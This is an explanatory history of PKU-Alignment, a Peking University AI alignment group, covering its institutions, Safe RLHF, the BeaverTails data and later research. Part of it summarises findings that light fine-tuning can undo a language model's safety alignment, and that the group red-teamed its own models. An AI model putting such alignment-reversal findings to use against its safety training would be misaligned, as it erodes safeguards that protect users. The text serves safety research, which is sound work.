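# PKU-Alignment: the history and members of Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University

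## Yaodong Yang's laboratory and the institutions around it

PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University in Beijing. It works on AI alignment, mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group is part of the laboratory of Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It releases code and data under its own name on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share software and models. On GitHub, the group says it tries to make language models safer and less toxic. Three of the four projects at the top of its GitHub page are tools for safe reinforcement learning, an older subject in which the system must keep some measure of harm under a limit while it learns.

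Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. This is hard because a system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still do something nobody wanted, if the people who trained it described the goal badly or left something out. A language model that has only learned to continue text from the internet may explain how to commit a crime as readily as how to bake bread, so it needs further training to treat the two requests differently.

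Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. With repeated attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. Multi-agent learning puts several agents into one environment. This is harder because the best action for each agent depends on what the others do, and the others are changing too. Researchers therefore borrow from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. For instance, they ask whether the agents will settle into an equilibrium, where none could gain by changing its strategy alone.

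Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies trial-and-error training to alignment. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The aim is that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward. Yang's laboratory was a reinforcement learning laboratory, so it already knew how to do much of this work.

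### Yang's path to Peking University

According to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a biography published for the Singapore Conference on AI, Yang studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and earned a master's degree at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London, which nominated his thesis for a dissertation prize from the computing society ACM. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile from a think tank that made him a fellow for 2024–2025, lists jobs as principal researcher at Huawei's British arm and senior manager at the insurer American International Group. The bibliography dblp's *Yaodong Yang 0001* places the Huawei job at the company's Noah's Ark Lab. Yang was then an assistant professor at King's College London, his last post before he returned to China. Peking University's profile, *Yaodong Yang*, records that he kept a visiting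 position at King's for a time after the move.

AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough* dates Yang's move to Beijing to 2022. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and a poor authority for a date, but 2022 is consistent with the university's website, which shows that Yang was running a research theme there by 19 December of that year.

That theme was multi-agent systems. Peking University's *Multi-Agent* (2022) lists Yang as the "Responsible Person" and Peng Lyu, Zhiqiang Wu and Fangwei Zhong as members. It describes the field as a mixture of deep reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and game theory, with applications including robot swarms, game-playing agents, computational economics and supply chains. It does not mention alignment or language models. The closest item to safety is reinforcement learning with measures of risk, listed between supply chains and the control of large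 dynamic systems. Yang's awards up to then fit this focus. He won a best system paper prize at a robot learning conference in 2020 and a prize for visionary ideas at the main multi-agent conference in 2021. His team also won a NeurIPS 2022 contest in dexterous manipulation, the skilled use of hands.

A university's division of research themes is limited evidence of what a professor works on, since he can supervise work outside the official heading, but Yang's biographies changed in the same direction over the next two years. The institute's undated profile gives his areas as reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems, game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It probably dates from late 2022 or 2023, since it mentions a 2022 award and credits him with some 70 conference papers, while the Singapore biography credits him with more than 100 publications. By 4 December 2023, his SCAI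 biography listed "AI alignment" between reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems. About a year later, his Berggruen Institute biography described his research mainly as "human-AI safe interaction and value alignment", with the older subjects as areas within it. Yang seems to have added alignment to the laboratory's work without dropping multi-agent research, since dblp lists plenty of the latter in 2025.

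### The institute, the laboratory and the group

Three names recur in the group's papers and web pages. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence is the part of Peking University that employs Yang. PAIR-Lab is his laboratory at the institute. PKU-Alignment is a group within PAIR-Lab. On a mirrored copy of its website, the group calls itself a "research interest group" under the laboratory. This loose term suggests people who share a subject, without the separate budget or staff a university centre would have.

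PAIR stands for PKU Alignment and Interaction Research, and alignment is only one of the laboratory's subjects. A mirrored copy of the PAIR Lab's site groups its research under reinforcement learning, game theory and alignment. Reinforcement learning includes safe and multi-agent learning, along with methods for learning from recorded data or from preferences. Alignment includes RLHF and "constitutional AI", in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Safe reinforcement learning is outside the alignment heading, although the alignment group maintains the software for it. A paper from Yang's laboratory may therefore have nothing to do with PKU-Alignment.

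The group may have named itself after OmniSafe, its software library for safe reinforcement learning, before it took the name PKU-Alignment. The software index Ecosyste.ms shows the name PKU-Alignment in use on GitHub on 15 May 2023, the day the group created its repository for Safe RLHF, its first well-known method for language models. The index had opened its record of the account on 15 April, possibly under another name. That name could have been *OmniSafeAI*, the name of a Hugging Face account with four members that links to PKU-Alignment's GitHub page. The Hugging Face account holds a single dataset of prompts, last updated on 22 April 2023. A broader name would have made sense that spring, when the group began to work on language models, but the link between the two accounts does not prove a renaming.

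The earliest dated use of "PAIR Lab" is more than half a year later, in the Singapore biography of December 2023, where the full name still lacks the word "Research". The laboratory surely existed before then in the sense that Yang had students and projects. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), submitted in May 2023, lists the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University as the only affiliation for all ten authors and mentions neither the laboratory nor the group in that line.

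### BIGAI and Song-Chun Zhu

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a separate non-profit research institute backed by the Beijing city government and two national ministries. It has close ties to Peking University, but there is much less evidence that PKU-Alignment is also a BIGAI group.

The strongest tie between PKU-Alignment and BIGAI is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher with a Harvard doctorate who spent 28 years in the United States and returned in September 2020 to found BIGAI. He directs BIGAI and also heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and its school of intelligence science, according to BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence"). Yang works at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so the tie reaches PKU-Alignment only through Zhu's position above him. It does not make the group's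 members BIGAI staff.

In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a joint state key laboratory for "cross-media" general AI, with Zhu as its director. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the laboratory, and the Chinese government designates such units for research on national priorities. It aims to build an agent that combines perception, reasoning, learning and social cooperation and that conforms to human feelings, ethics and values. BIGAI's description of the laboratory names the university as its partner but does not mention Yang or PKU-Alignment, although the aim of conforming to human values sounds like alignment and Yang's group would be an obvious contributor. The brochure also describes a municipal key laboratory on AI safety and standards, again without mentioning Yang or the group. That laboratory's programme includes value alignment and attack tests on large models,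 the closest that BIGAI's published plans come to the group's subject.

The institutions are also linked through teaching. In 2021 Zhu started experimental undergraduate classes in general AI, the "Tong classes", at Peking University and Tsinghua University. The Peking University class draws on the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yuanpei College (an undergraduate college of the university) and BIGAI, so its students meet researchers from both the university and BIGAI early. A doctoral programme followed in 2023 with support from the Ministry of Education, and each of its students has one supervisor at a university and another at BIGAI. The programme extends well beyond Peking University, and two of the students who describe it in the brochure are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Science and Technology of China. Programmes like these would give a student of Yang's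 an easy route to a second affiliation, but whether a particular student took it has to be checked individually.

In BIGAI's plan, university professors and their graduate students do exploratory research, institutes like BIGAI build large shared platforms and integrate the results, and joint laboratories with companies bring them into use. Yang's laboratory fits the university role, but its methods differ from BIGAI's. Instead of models that depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, BIGAI promotes "small data, big tasks", in which an agent acts on built-in values and understands causes. Its showpiece is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl whom the institute unveiled in 2024. PKU-Alignment has spent most of its effort since 2023 on the large language models that this programme was meant to improve on. Both groups are concerned with machine values, but BIGAI wants to build them into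 the architecture, while RLHF adds them afterwards from human judgements.

dblp lists seven works from 2025 and 2026 that Zhu and Yang co-wrote. Most deal with social reasoning, world models (a system's internal picture of how its surroundings behave) or simulated societies. Two are directly about alignment. One studies how to evaluate language models against differing human values, and the other is the large survey of AI alignment that the group first released in 2023. Jiaming Ji, the first author of many of the group's papers, co-wrote only the survey among these seven. Zhu did not co-write the group's main 2025 papers on preference data, resistance to alignment or the safety of models that handle images. So Zhu's work with Yang mostly involves other parts of Yang's laboratory, and the only one of the seven works that involves PKU-Alignment itself is the survey, which has 29 authors.

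Affiliation lines would be better evidence than co-authorship, but they vary by paper and author. The OmniSafe paper has no BIGAI affiliation, but that is evidence only about that paper. BIGAI's *科研成果* ("Research output") includes *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose title falls within Yang's older field. The list gives titles without authors, so it cannot show who held a BIGAI post. Even if Yang did, the paper would connect BIGAI with his multi-agent research, and a link to the alignment group would need separate evidence.

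### BAAI and Yang's safety posts

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a different organisation, though the two are often confused because of their similar English names. BAAI dates from November 2018, almost two years before BIGAI, and describes itself as a non-profit hub whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. BIGAI, by contrast, has a single founder, Zhu, and a single research programme. The Chinese names are less alike, as people call BAAI Zhiyuan and BIGAI Tongyanyuan, a short form of its full name.

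The Berggruen Institute lists Yang as Chief Scientist for LLM (large language model) Safety at BAAI. Its profile, from his 2024–2025 fellowship, does not say when the appointment began. His Singapore biography of December 2023 does not mention the post, which suggests that he started in 2024, though the biography may simply have omitted it. None of these profiles gives him a comparable title at BIGAI, whose founder heads Yang's department, so his personal role in AI safety is better documented at BAAI.

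He holds other safety posts through Peking University. His biography in the university's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists him as chief scientist of a unit at the university's innovation centre in Lin-gang, a special economic zone in Shanghai, and as executive director of a Center for AI Safety and Governance. It gives no dates for either post, but it most likely describes the situation in 2024. It mentions Aligner, a correction method that the group published that year, and gives Yang over four thousand citations, while the Berggruen profile gives more than five thousand.

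The Lin-gang unit is one of the few bodies around Yang with a documented connection to PKU-Alignment's output. Peking University presents the group's safety dataset BeaverTails, its Safe RLHF algorithm and Aligner as the foundation of the unit's work, and promises benefits for small companies, schools, hospitals and banks. This description reads like promotional material for technology transfer, and its claim that the research leads the industry deserves skepticism. Yang had secured more than 30 million yuan in project funding from the National Natural Science Foundation, the science ministry, city commissions and laboratories shared with companies. That total covers all of his research, and it is unclear how much went to alignment.

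More recently, AcademicJobs has listed him as assistant dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and as chief scientist of a joint laboratory with PsiBot, a robotics company. Neither is a safety post, and the robotics job returns to interests he had before 2023. It also gives his own laboratory a reason to study how the methods it developed for chatbots would work on robots.

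## From safe reinforcement learning to language models, 2022 to 2023

Yang's students worked on simulated robots before they worked on chatbots, and their best-known method for language models uses the mathematics of the earlier work almost unchanged. In both cases, a system has to pursue a goal while keeping some kind of harm under a limit. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly without knocking people over. Its designer could subtract points from the reward for each collision, but would have to guess how many. If the penalty is too small, the robot will run into people to save time, and if it is too large, the robot may not move at all.

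### Reward under a limit

Safe reinforcement learning avoids the guess by keeping two separate scores, a reward for the task and a cost for the harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, give the standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process. Each action brings a cost as well as a reward. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. If R(π) is the expected total reward under that policy and C(π) the expected total cost, the problem is to

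maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where b is the limit. Later steps usually count for less, so R(π) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1, and the cost has the same form. A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost and limit. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, so a single run can exceed the limit even when the policy meets it.

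A common way to solve the problem is to merge the two scores into one:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − b).

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. While average harm is above the limit, λ rises and harmful actions are penalized more. Once it is below the limit, λ falls and the agent can focus more on its task. Ideally, λ settles where the policy just meets the limit. The designer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which is usually easier than choosing the penalty directly.

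### The software for simulated robots

By 2022 researchers had plenty of algorithms for this problem but poor shared tools. In 2019 OpenAI had released Safety Gym, a set of test environments, along with code for four algorithms. Ji and colleagues complain in their OmniSafe paper that OpenAI never updated this code, which relied on a long-abandoned version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Safety Gym also depended on a package that lost support after 2021 to connect to its physics simulator.

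The group's first answer was Safe-Policy-Optimization, or SafePO, a collection of baselines, which are existing algorithms that researchers can compare a new one against. It was public by September 2022, when the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) listed it among the field's resources. By late 2023 it held 16 algorithms, each in a single file so that a reader could follow the whole method in one place.

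OmniSafe is a larger library for building new algorithms. It separates the learning method from the code that handles the environment, so researchers can change one without changing the other. It also covers methods that learn from recorded data or from a model of the environment. Its documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* provides the settings, training logs and scripts needed to repeat its tests.

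Safety-Gymnasium supplies the environments. It kept three robots from Safety Gym and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and tasks for several agents and for a pair of robotic hands. A robot might have to push a box to a target or press a series of buttons. The robot receives a penalty for entering a danger zone, hitting a pillar or disturbing a fragile vase. The Safety-Gymnasium paper compares SafePO's 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Yifan Zhong, one of its ten authors, lists BIGAI as a second affiliation.

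The group's work on robots and language models overlapped. In May 2023 it submitted the OmniSafe paper and created its Safe RLHF repository, and in October it released the Safety-Gymnasium and Safe RLHF papers. Safe RLHF has eight authors, six of whom also wrote OmniSafe. The two lines of work also shared an algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier λ to PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The sample code in the OmniSafe paper trains a robot with PPO-Lagrangian, and the group also used it for its first language model.

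In the language version, the policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A simulator can detect a broken vase, but there was no comparable way to detect a harmful answer, so the group had to learn the cost from human judgements.

### BeaverTails

Ji, Liu and colleagues published *BeaverTails*, a dataset of such judgements, in July 2023. They took questions from existing collections of hostile prompts, including one released by the AI company Anthropic, and kept only the opening question of each conversation. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model from Stanford University, wrote several answers to each question for the first version of the dataset.

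A team of more than 70 crowdworkers then labelled the answers in two stages. They began by checking each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violations
- drugs and weapons
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
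- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A question-answer pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The question and answer were labeled together, so a pair with a dangerous question could still be safe if the answer removed the risk.

In the next stage, the workers compared answers to the same question and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The paper's example is a request for a way to make methamphetamine. A detailed recipe ranks high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. With only one ranking, each worker would have to decide how much each quality matters, and workers would disagree.

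The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, counting repeat labels. It has 99,734 distinct pairs, drawn from 16,851 prompts, and each received about three labels. The workers marked 55% of the pairs unsafe. They also produced 361,903 comparisons for each of the two criteria.

The labels are noisy. Workers agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Choosing between two answers at random would produce 50% agreement. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their workers had similar cultural backgrounds and that categories such as animal abuse have few examples.

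The same paper contains an early test of the cost limit on a language model. The group trained Alpaca-7B on the smaller version of the data and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to compare its answers with those of the original. The trained model won 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. A model trained on a single overall ranking won 65% and 69%. This supports separating the two judgements, although the second model also lacked the adjustable multiplier, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

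### Safe RLHF step by step

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) described the full method that October. The first author, Josef Dai, appears on some of the group's other papers as Juntao Dai. According to Ecosyste.ms, which copies the project's own news page, the machine learning conference ICLR 2024 accepted the paper as a "spotlight", a distinction for stronger submissions.

The method trains a separate model on each of the two sets of judgements. The reward model works as in ordinary RLHF but learns only from the helpfulness rankings. If two answers have rewards R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Comparisons alone cannot show where harm begins, because adding ten to every cost would leave the differences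 unchanged. The group therefore also trains the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, which push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that a limit on cost has a fixed reference point.

Take a constructed example. Answer A has reward 3 and cost 2, while answer B has reward 1 and cost −1. The models predict that people would find A more helpful 88% of the time and more harmful 95% of the time. Training scores each answer as reward − λ × cost:

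| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 2/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | tie |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

As λ rises past 2/3, training begins to favour the safe answer over the helpful but harmful one.

Dai and colleagues first set the goal that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limit the average cost instead. During training they keep a running average of recent costs and use it to adjust λ, updating its logarithm so that λ stays positive. Another penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its state at the start of the round.

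The group ran the whole procedure three times, starting from its own reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Each round used answers from the latest model, fresh human labels and newly trained reward and cost models. By the second round the model could handle most of the public hostile prompts, so the researchers attacked it themselves and added the kinds of prompt that still drew harmful answers. They also lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3, so the average answer had to score well below the line between safe and harmful.

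Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. A model that refused every request would also score well on this measure, so the helpfulness results matter as much. Human judges and GPT-4 compared the models in pairs, and the group converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness with the human judges and 245 with GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, this means the human judges would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 80%. Beaver-v3 also gained 238 points for harmlessness with the human judges and 268 with GPT-4.

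These improvements are large, but the starting point was weak because nobody had trained Alpaca-7B to be safe. The test also resembled the training, since the group assembled the prompts itself, partly from its own attacks, and crowdworkers on the project judged the answers. The 2.45% therefore measures how well the model learned the group's idea of harm, and another team's prompts or standards could give a higher figure.

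The group also tested whether λ needs to change during training. It trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight could do just as well. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that, once the reward and cost models are fixed, solving the constrained problem requires finding only one number, the best λ. Adjusting λ during training is useful because nobody knows that number in advance. Chittepu and colleagues instead estimate it from a small set of prompts and use it to choose among an existing model's answers, without retraining the model.

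### Harmful answers under a safe average

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits the average cost of a model's answers rather than the cost of each answer. Suppose a model gives answer A, with a cost of 2, one third of the time and answer B, with a cost of −1, two thirds of the time. Its average cost is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, which exactly meets a limit of zero even though one answer in three is harmful. If these are the only answers available and A earns more reward, this mixture is the best solution to the constrained problem, because more of A would break the limit and less of A would reduce the reward.

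The robot tasks were less exposed to this problem. A robot that avoids the vases has a cost of zero, which cannot offset the cost of another run, whereas a very safe answer in Safe RLHF has a negative cost that can cancel out a harmful one. Lowering the limit to −3, as the group did, reduces the problem but does not remove it if some answers score far below −3.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this effect "safety compensation" and reports it in practice. Near the end of a Safe RLHF run, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe. This shows that the method can leave many harmful answers in place, though it does not contradict the 2.45%, which comes from a different run and from human labels after three rounds. The paper proposes counting only positive costs. Answer A then has a cost of 2 and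 answer B a cost of 0, so the average can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost.

Some later remedies still limit the average but enforce that limit more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets the limit. This helps when a small sample makes a model look safer than it is, but it does not stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average exceeds the limit. At a limit of zero, this method would still not penalize the mixture of A and B. The paper defends limiting the average by arguing that a limit on every possible answer would let the single worst case dominate training and make it brittle.

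Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, directly address the safety of individual answers. Most of them worked at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, Yang's former employer. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts from it as the model writes. The budget never grows, and a very large penalty steers the model away from continuations that would use it up. They prove that the ideal version is safe with a probability approaching one. In their tests, 91.04% of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with the Peking University group's Beaver-v3.

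*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposed a limit on the whole distribution of costs. The trained model should exceed any given level of harm no more often than a reference model does. This limit accounts for rare but severely harmful answers, but it is only as strict as the reference model is safe. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a model can also break the limit during training, while λ is still adjusting, when people may already see or use it. Their method takes smaller steps near the limit and, with high probability, keeps every version of the model within it. In their experiments, the older approach repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best possible reward. The new method also needs a starting model that already meets the limit, and Alpaca-7B might not have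 qualified.

Most of these remedies still depend on a learned measure of harm, and changing the limit cannot catch a harmful answer that this measure rates as safe. The group's cost model correctly classified 96% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two, when the prompts included the researchers' own attacks.

### The alignment survey

*AI Alignment* (2023), the group's survey of the field, came out in the same month as Safe RLHF. It proposes four goals for AI systems, abbreviated RICE. Robustness means a system keeps working as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Interpretability means people can understand how the system reaches its outputs, and controllability means they can direct and correct it. Ethicality means the system respects human values and social norms.

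The survey divides research into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment trains systems to be aligned. It includes learning from feedback, such as Safe RLHF, and learning that still works when conditions differ from those in training. Backward alignment consists of assurance, which checks whether systems are aligned through methods such as safety testing, and governance of their use, which has little to do with the group's work on robots and chatbots.

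The group announced *AI Alignment* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, and asked readers to point out errors and missing references. *AI Alignment* cited posts from LessWrong and other forums alongside academic papers. It was meant for AI researchers who did not know the field.

The journal version appeared in 2026. It has 29 authors, which is unusually many for the group. Safe RLHF has eight, and BeaverTails, OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium have ten each.

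## Wider research and use outside the university, 2024 to 2026

For most of 2024, the group worked on problems that limiting unsafe behavior during training does not solve, such as how to improve a model that is too large to retrain or whose weights are not available. In March 2025, the group returned to training with such limits, this time for robots and for models that read images.

### A small model that corrects a larger one

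Safe RLHF is expensive because developers have to run reinforcement learning on the model itself and repeat it for each new model. They also need access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by leaving the larger model unchanged and using a small model to correct its answers. The small model reads a question and the larger model's answer, then writes a corrected answer. Aligner uses neither reinforcement learning nor a limit on measured harm, so the balance between helpfulness and harm depends on the corrections used as training examples.

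For those examples, the group collected open models' answers to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers to follow written principles, leaving unchanged any that already did. The group trained the small model first to copy answers and then to correct them. It estimated that ordinary RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 22.5 times the training resources of a 7-billion-parameter Aligner.

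The group tested the same Aligner on 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The paper's abstract gives an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version, while the main text gives 21.9%. In the paper's table of results, the higher figure matches the average for tests of empathy and reasoning about dialogue, and the lower one matches the average helpfulness score on two sets of hostile questions. The lower figure is more comparable with the group's earlier work. Harmlessness improved by 23.8% on the hostile questions. The gains were uneven, and Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had safety training, became 6.6% less helpful on one of the two sets.

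Aligner also slows a chatbot down, because a second model has to rewrite each finished answer. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones.

### New data on harm and on changing values

The group still needed better labels for harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a successor to BeaverTails, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. It expands the categories of harm from 14 to 19, with additions including cybercrime, human trafficking and copyright issues. It also grades unsafe pairs by severity. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires intervention by professionals or the government. Severe harm typically affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

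Models wrote most of the prompts, and people and AI labelled the answers together. The group then repeated Safe RLHF on Alpaca2-7B, a small chatbot it had trained. The model trained with BeaverTails beat the original on harmlessness in 63.8% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 78.7%. Using the new data raised these rates to 94.0% and 87.4%. The cost model still learned only from safe and unsafe labels and from comparisons, so severity did not directly raise the cost of an answer. The group used the severity grades for a separate filter, which distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy but correctly graded only 64% of the most severe cases.

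All such labels record what people think now. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers whether models trained on today's judgements could entrench today's moral mistakes, as a model trained on the opinions of an earlier century might have defended slavery. The group gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time. It scored each model's values on 19 dimensions and set three tasks for alignment methods: to keep up with changing values, to predict later ones, and to avoid holding back a simulated society when the AI and the society learn from each other.

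Qiu and colleagues compared methods that realigned the model to each new century with methods that extended past trends into the future. Neither kind was consistently better, though simply projecting the latest change generally did worse than realigning to each century. They call these results exploratory. The text is almost entirely in English, and by the paper's counts more than two thirds of it comes from one collection of legal documents. The scoring for the second and third tasks also rewards closeness to later values, which in effect treats whatever came later as progress.

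### Why fine-tuning wears off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the group's most prominent paper of that year, questioned how long any of this training lasts. It won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Other researchers had found that a little further fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data was harmless. The paper argues that this happens because models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return to the behaviour they had after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. "Resist" refers to this statistical tendency and does not imply that the model wants to avoid alignment.

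In the formal definition, developers align a model p₀ on a dataset to get p₁. The model is elastic if a simple procedure with a much smaller dataset can bring p₁ back to within a small distance of p₀.

To explain why this might happen, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits (one bit for a probability of 1/2, three for 1/8), so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Suppose the pre-training data is k times as large as the alignment data, and someone then adds a third, much smaller dataset. The paper's theorem is that the model's fit to the alignment data changes k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data, up to a constant factor. If k is a million, a third dataset that barely changes the fit to the pre-training data could wipe out the alignment.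 Ji and colleagues compare the two original datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, with identical parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical weakness. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It gives a reason to expect elasticity, but not a reliable estimate of how strong the effect will be in a real model.

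One experiment tested *resistance*, the idea that moving a model away from pre-training is harder than moving it back. The group fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. It then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the result may only reflect that earlier versions write answers that are easier to predict.

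Another experiment tested *rebound*, the idea that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. The group trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. In one task, the good examples were positive film reviews and the bad ones were negative reviews. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and the cost model from Safe RLHF scored the results. Models with more good training started better but ended worse after the bad examples. Their scores dropped quickly and then levelled off, which is consistent with a return to an earlier state. The effect also appeared when the group reversed the training order in the film-review task, so elasticity can undo bad training as well as good training.

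Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their good behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. More pre-training had the same effect in TinyLlama, a small open model. The group compared versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and later added versions saved after 0.1 to 1 trillion.

The models and training in these tests differ greatly from those of the leading systems of 2026. The trend with size comes from three models of at most 7 billion parameters. Qwen1.5-72B was also elastic in the film-review task, but one larger model cannot show whether the effect keeps growing. The group's fine-tuning was also very light. Companies now train their best models for much longer after pre-training, often with reinforcement learning. If the ratio between the datasets matters as the theorem implies, this longer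 training could make alignment harder to undo. Ji and colleagues did not follow models through their whole training, citing cost, and did not establish how much data is needed before elasticity appears.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level after reverse training still gave higher probability to their first fine-tuning data than the original model did, and generally more so after longer fine-tuning. This is compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pre-training cannot by itself explain why an effect of the first fine-tuning remains. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the theory to identify risky training data. It selects examples whose target answers are far from what the aligned model would predict, since these are the most likely to make the model return to its old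 behaviour.

Elasticity poses a problem for the group's own methods. A model that meets the limit on harmful output at the end of Safe RLHF can lose that safety as soon as someone fine-tunes it again, which anyone can do once the model is public. Ji and colleagues warn that cheap ways to reverse alignment would make open release more dangerous. They suggest removing harmful text before pre-training, though they consider this expensive. They also call for more robust alignment methods but don't propose one.

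### Images, sound and robots

By late 2024 the group had moved beyond text. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects 200,000 human preferences about text, images, audio and video. People agree less about which answer is better when other media are involved. In a check with ten annotators, agreement was 73.2% for text but 58.7% for sound generated from text. The group therefore added written feedback explaining what is wrong with an answer and how to improve it. With the feedback, agreement on generated sound rose to 64.3%.

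The training method also uses this feedback. One model learns to write critiques, another uses them to revise its answers, and the pairs of old and new answers become preference data. The paper reports an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF. This average overstates the difference because the ratio becomes huge wherever ordinary RLHF achieves almost nothing. In a video question-answering test, for instance, a model that started at 3.01 gained 0.02 with ordinary RLHF and 0.28 with the new method. The project aimed to make models follow instructions well, and its training had no cost constraint.

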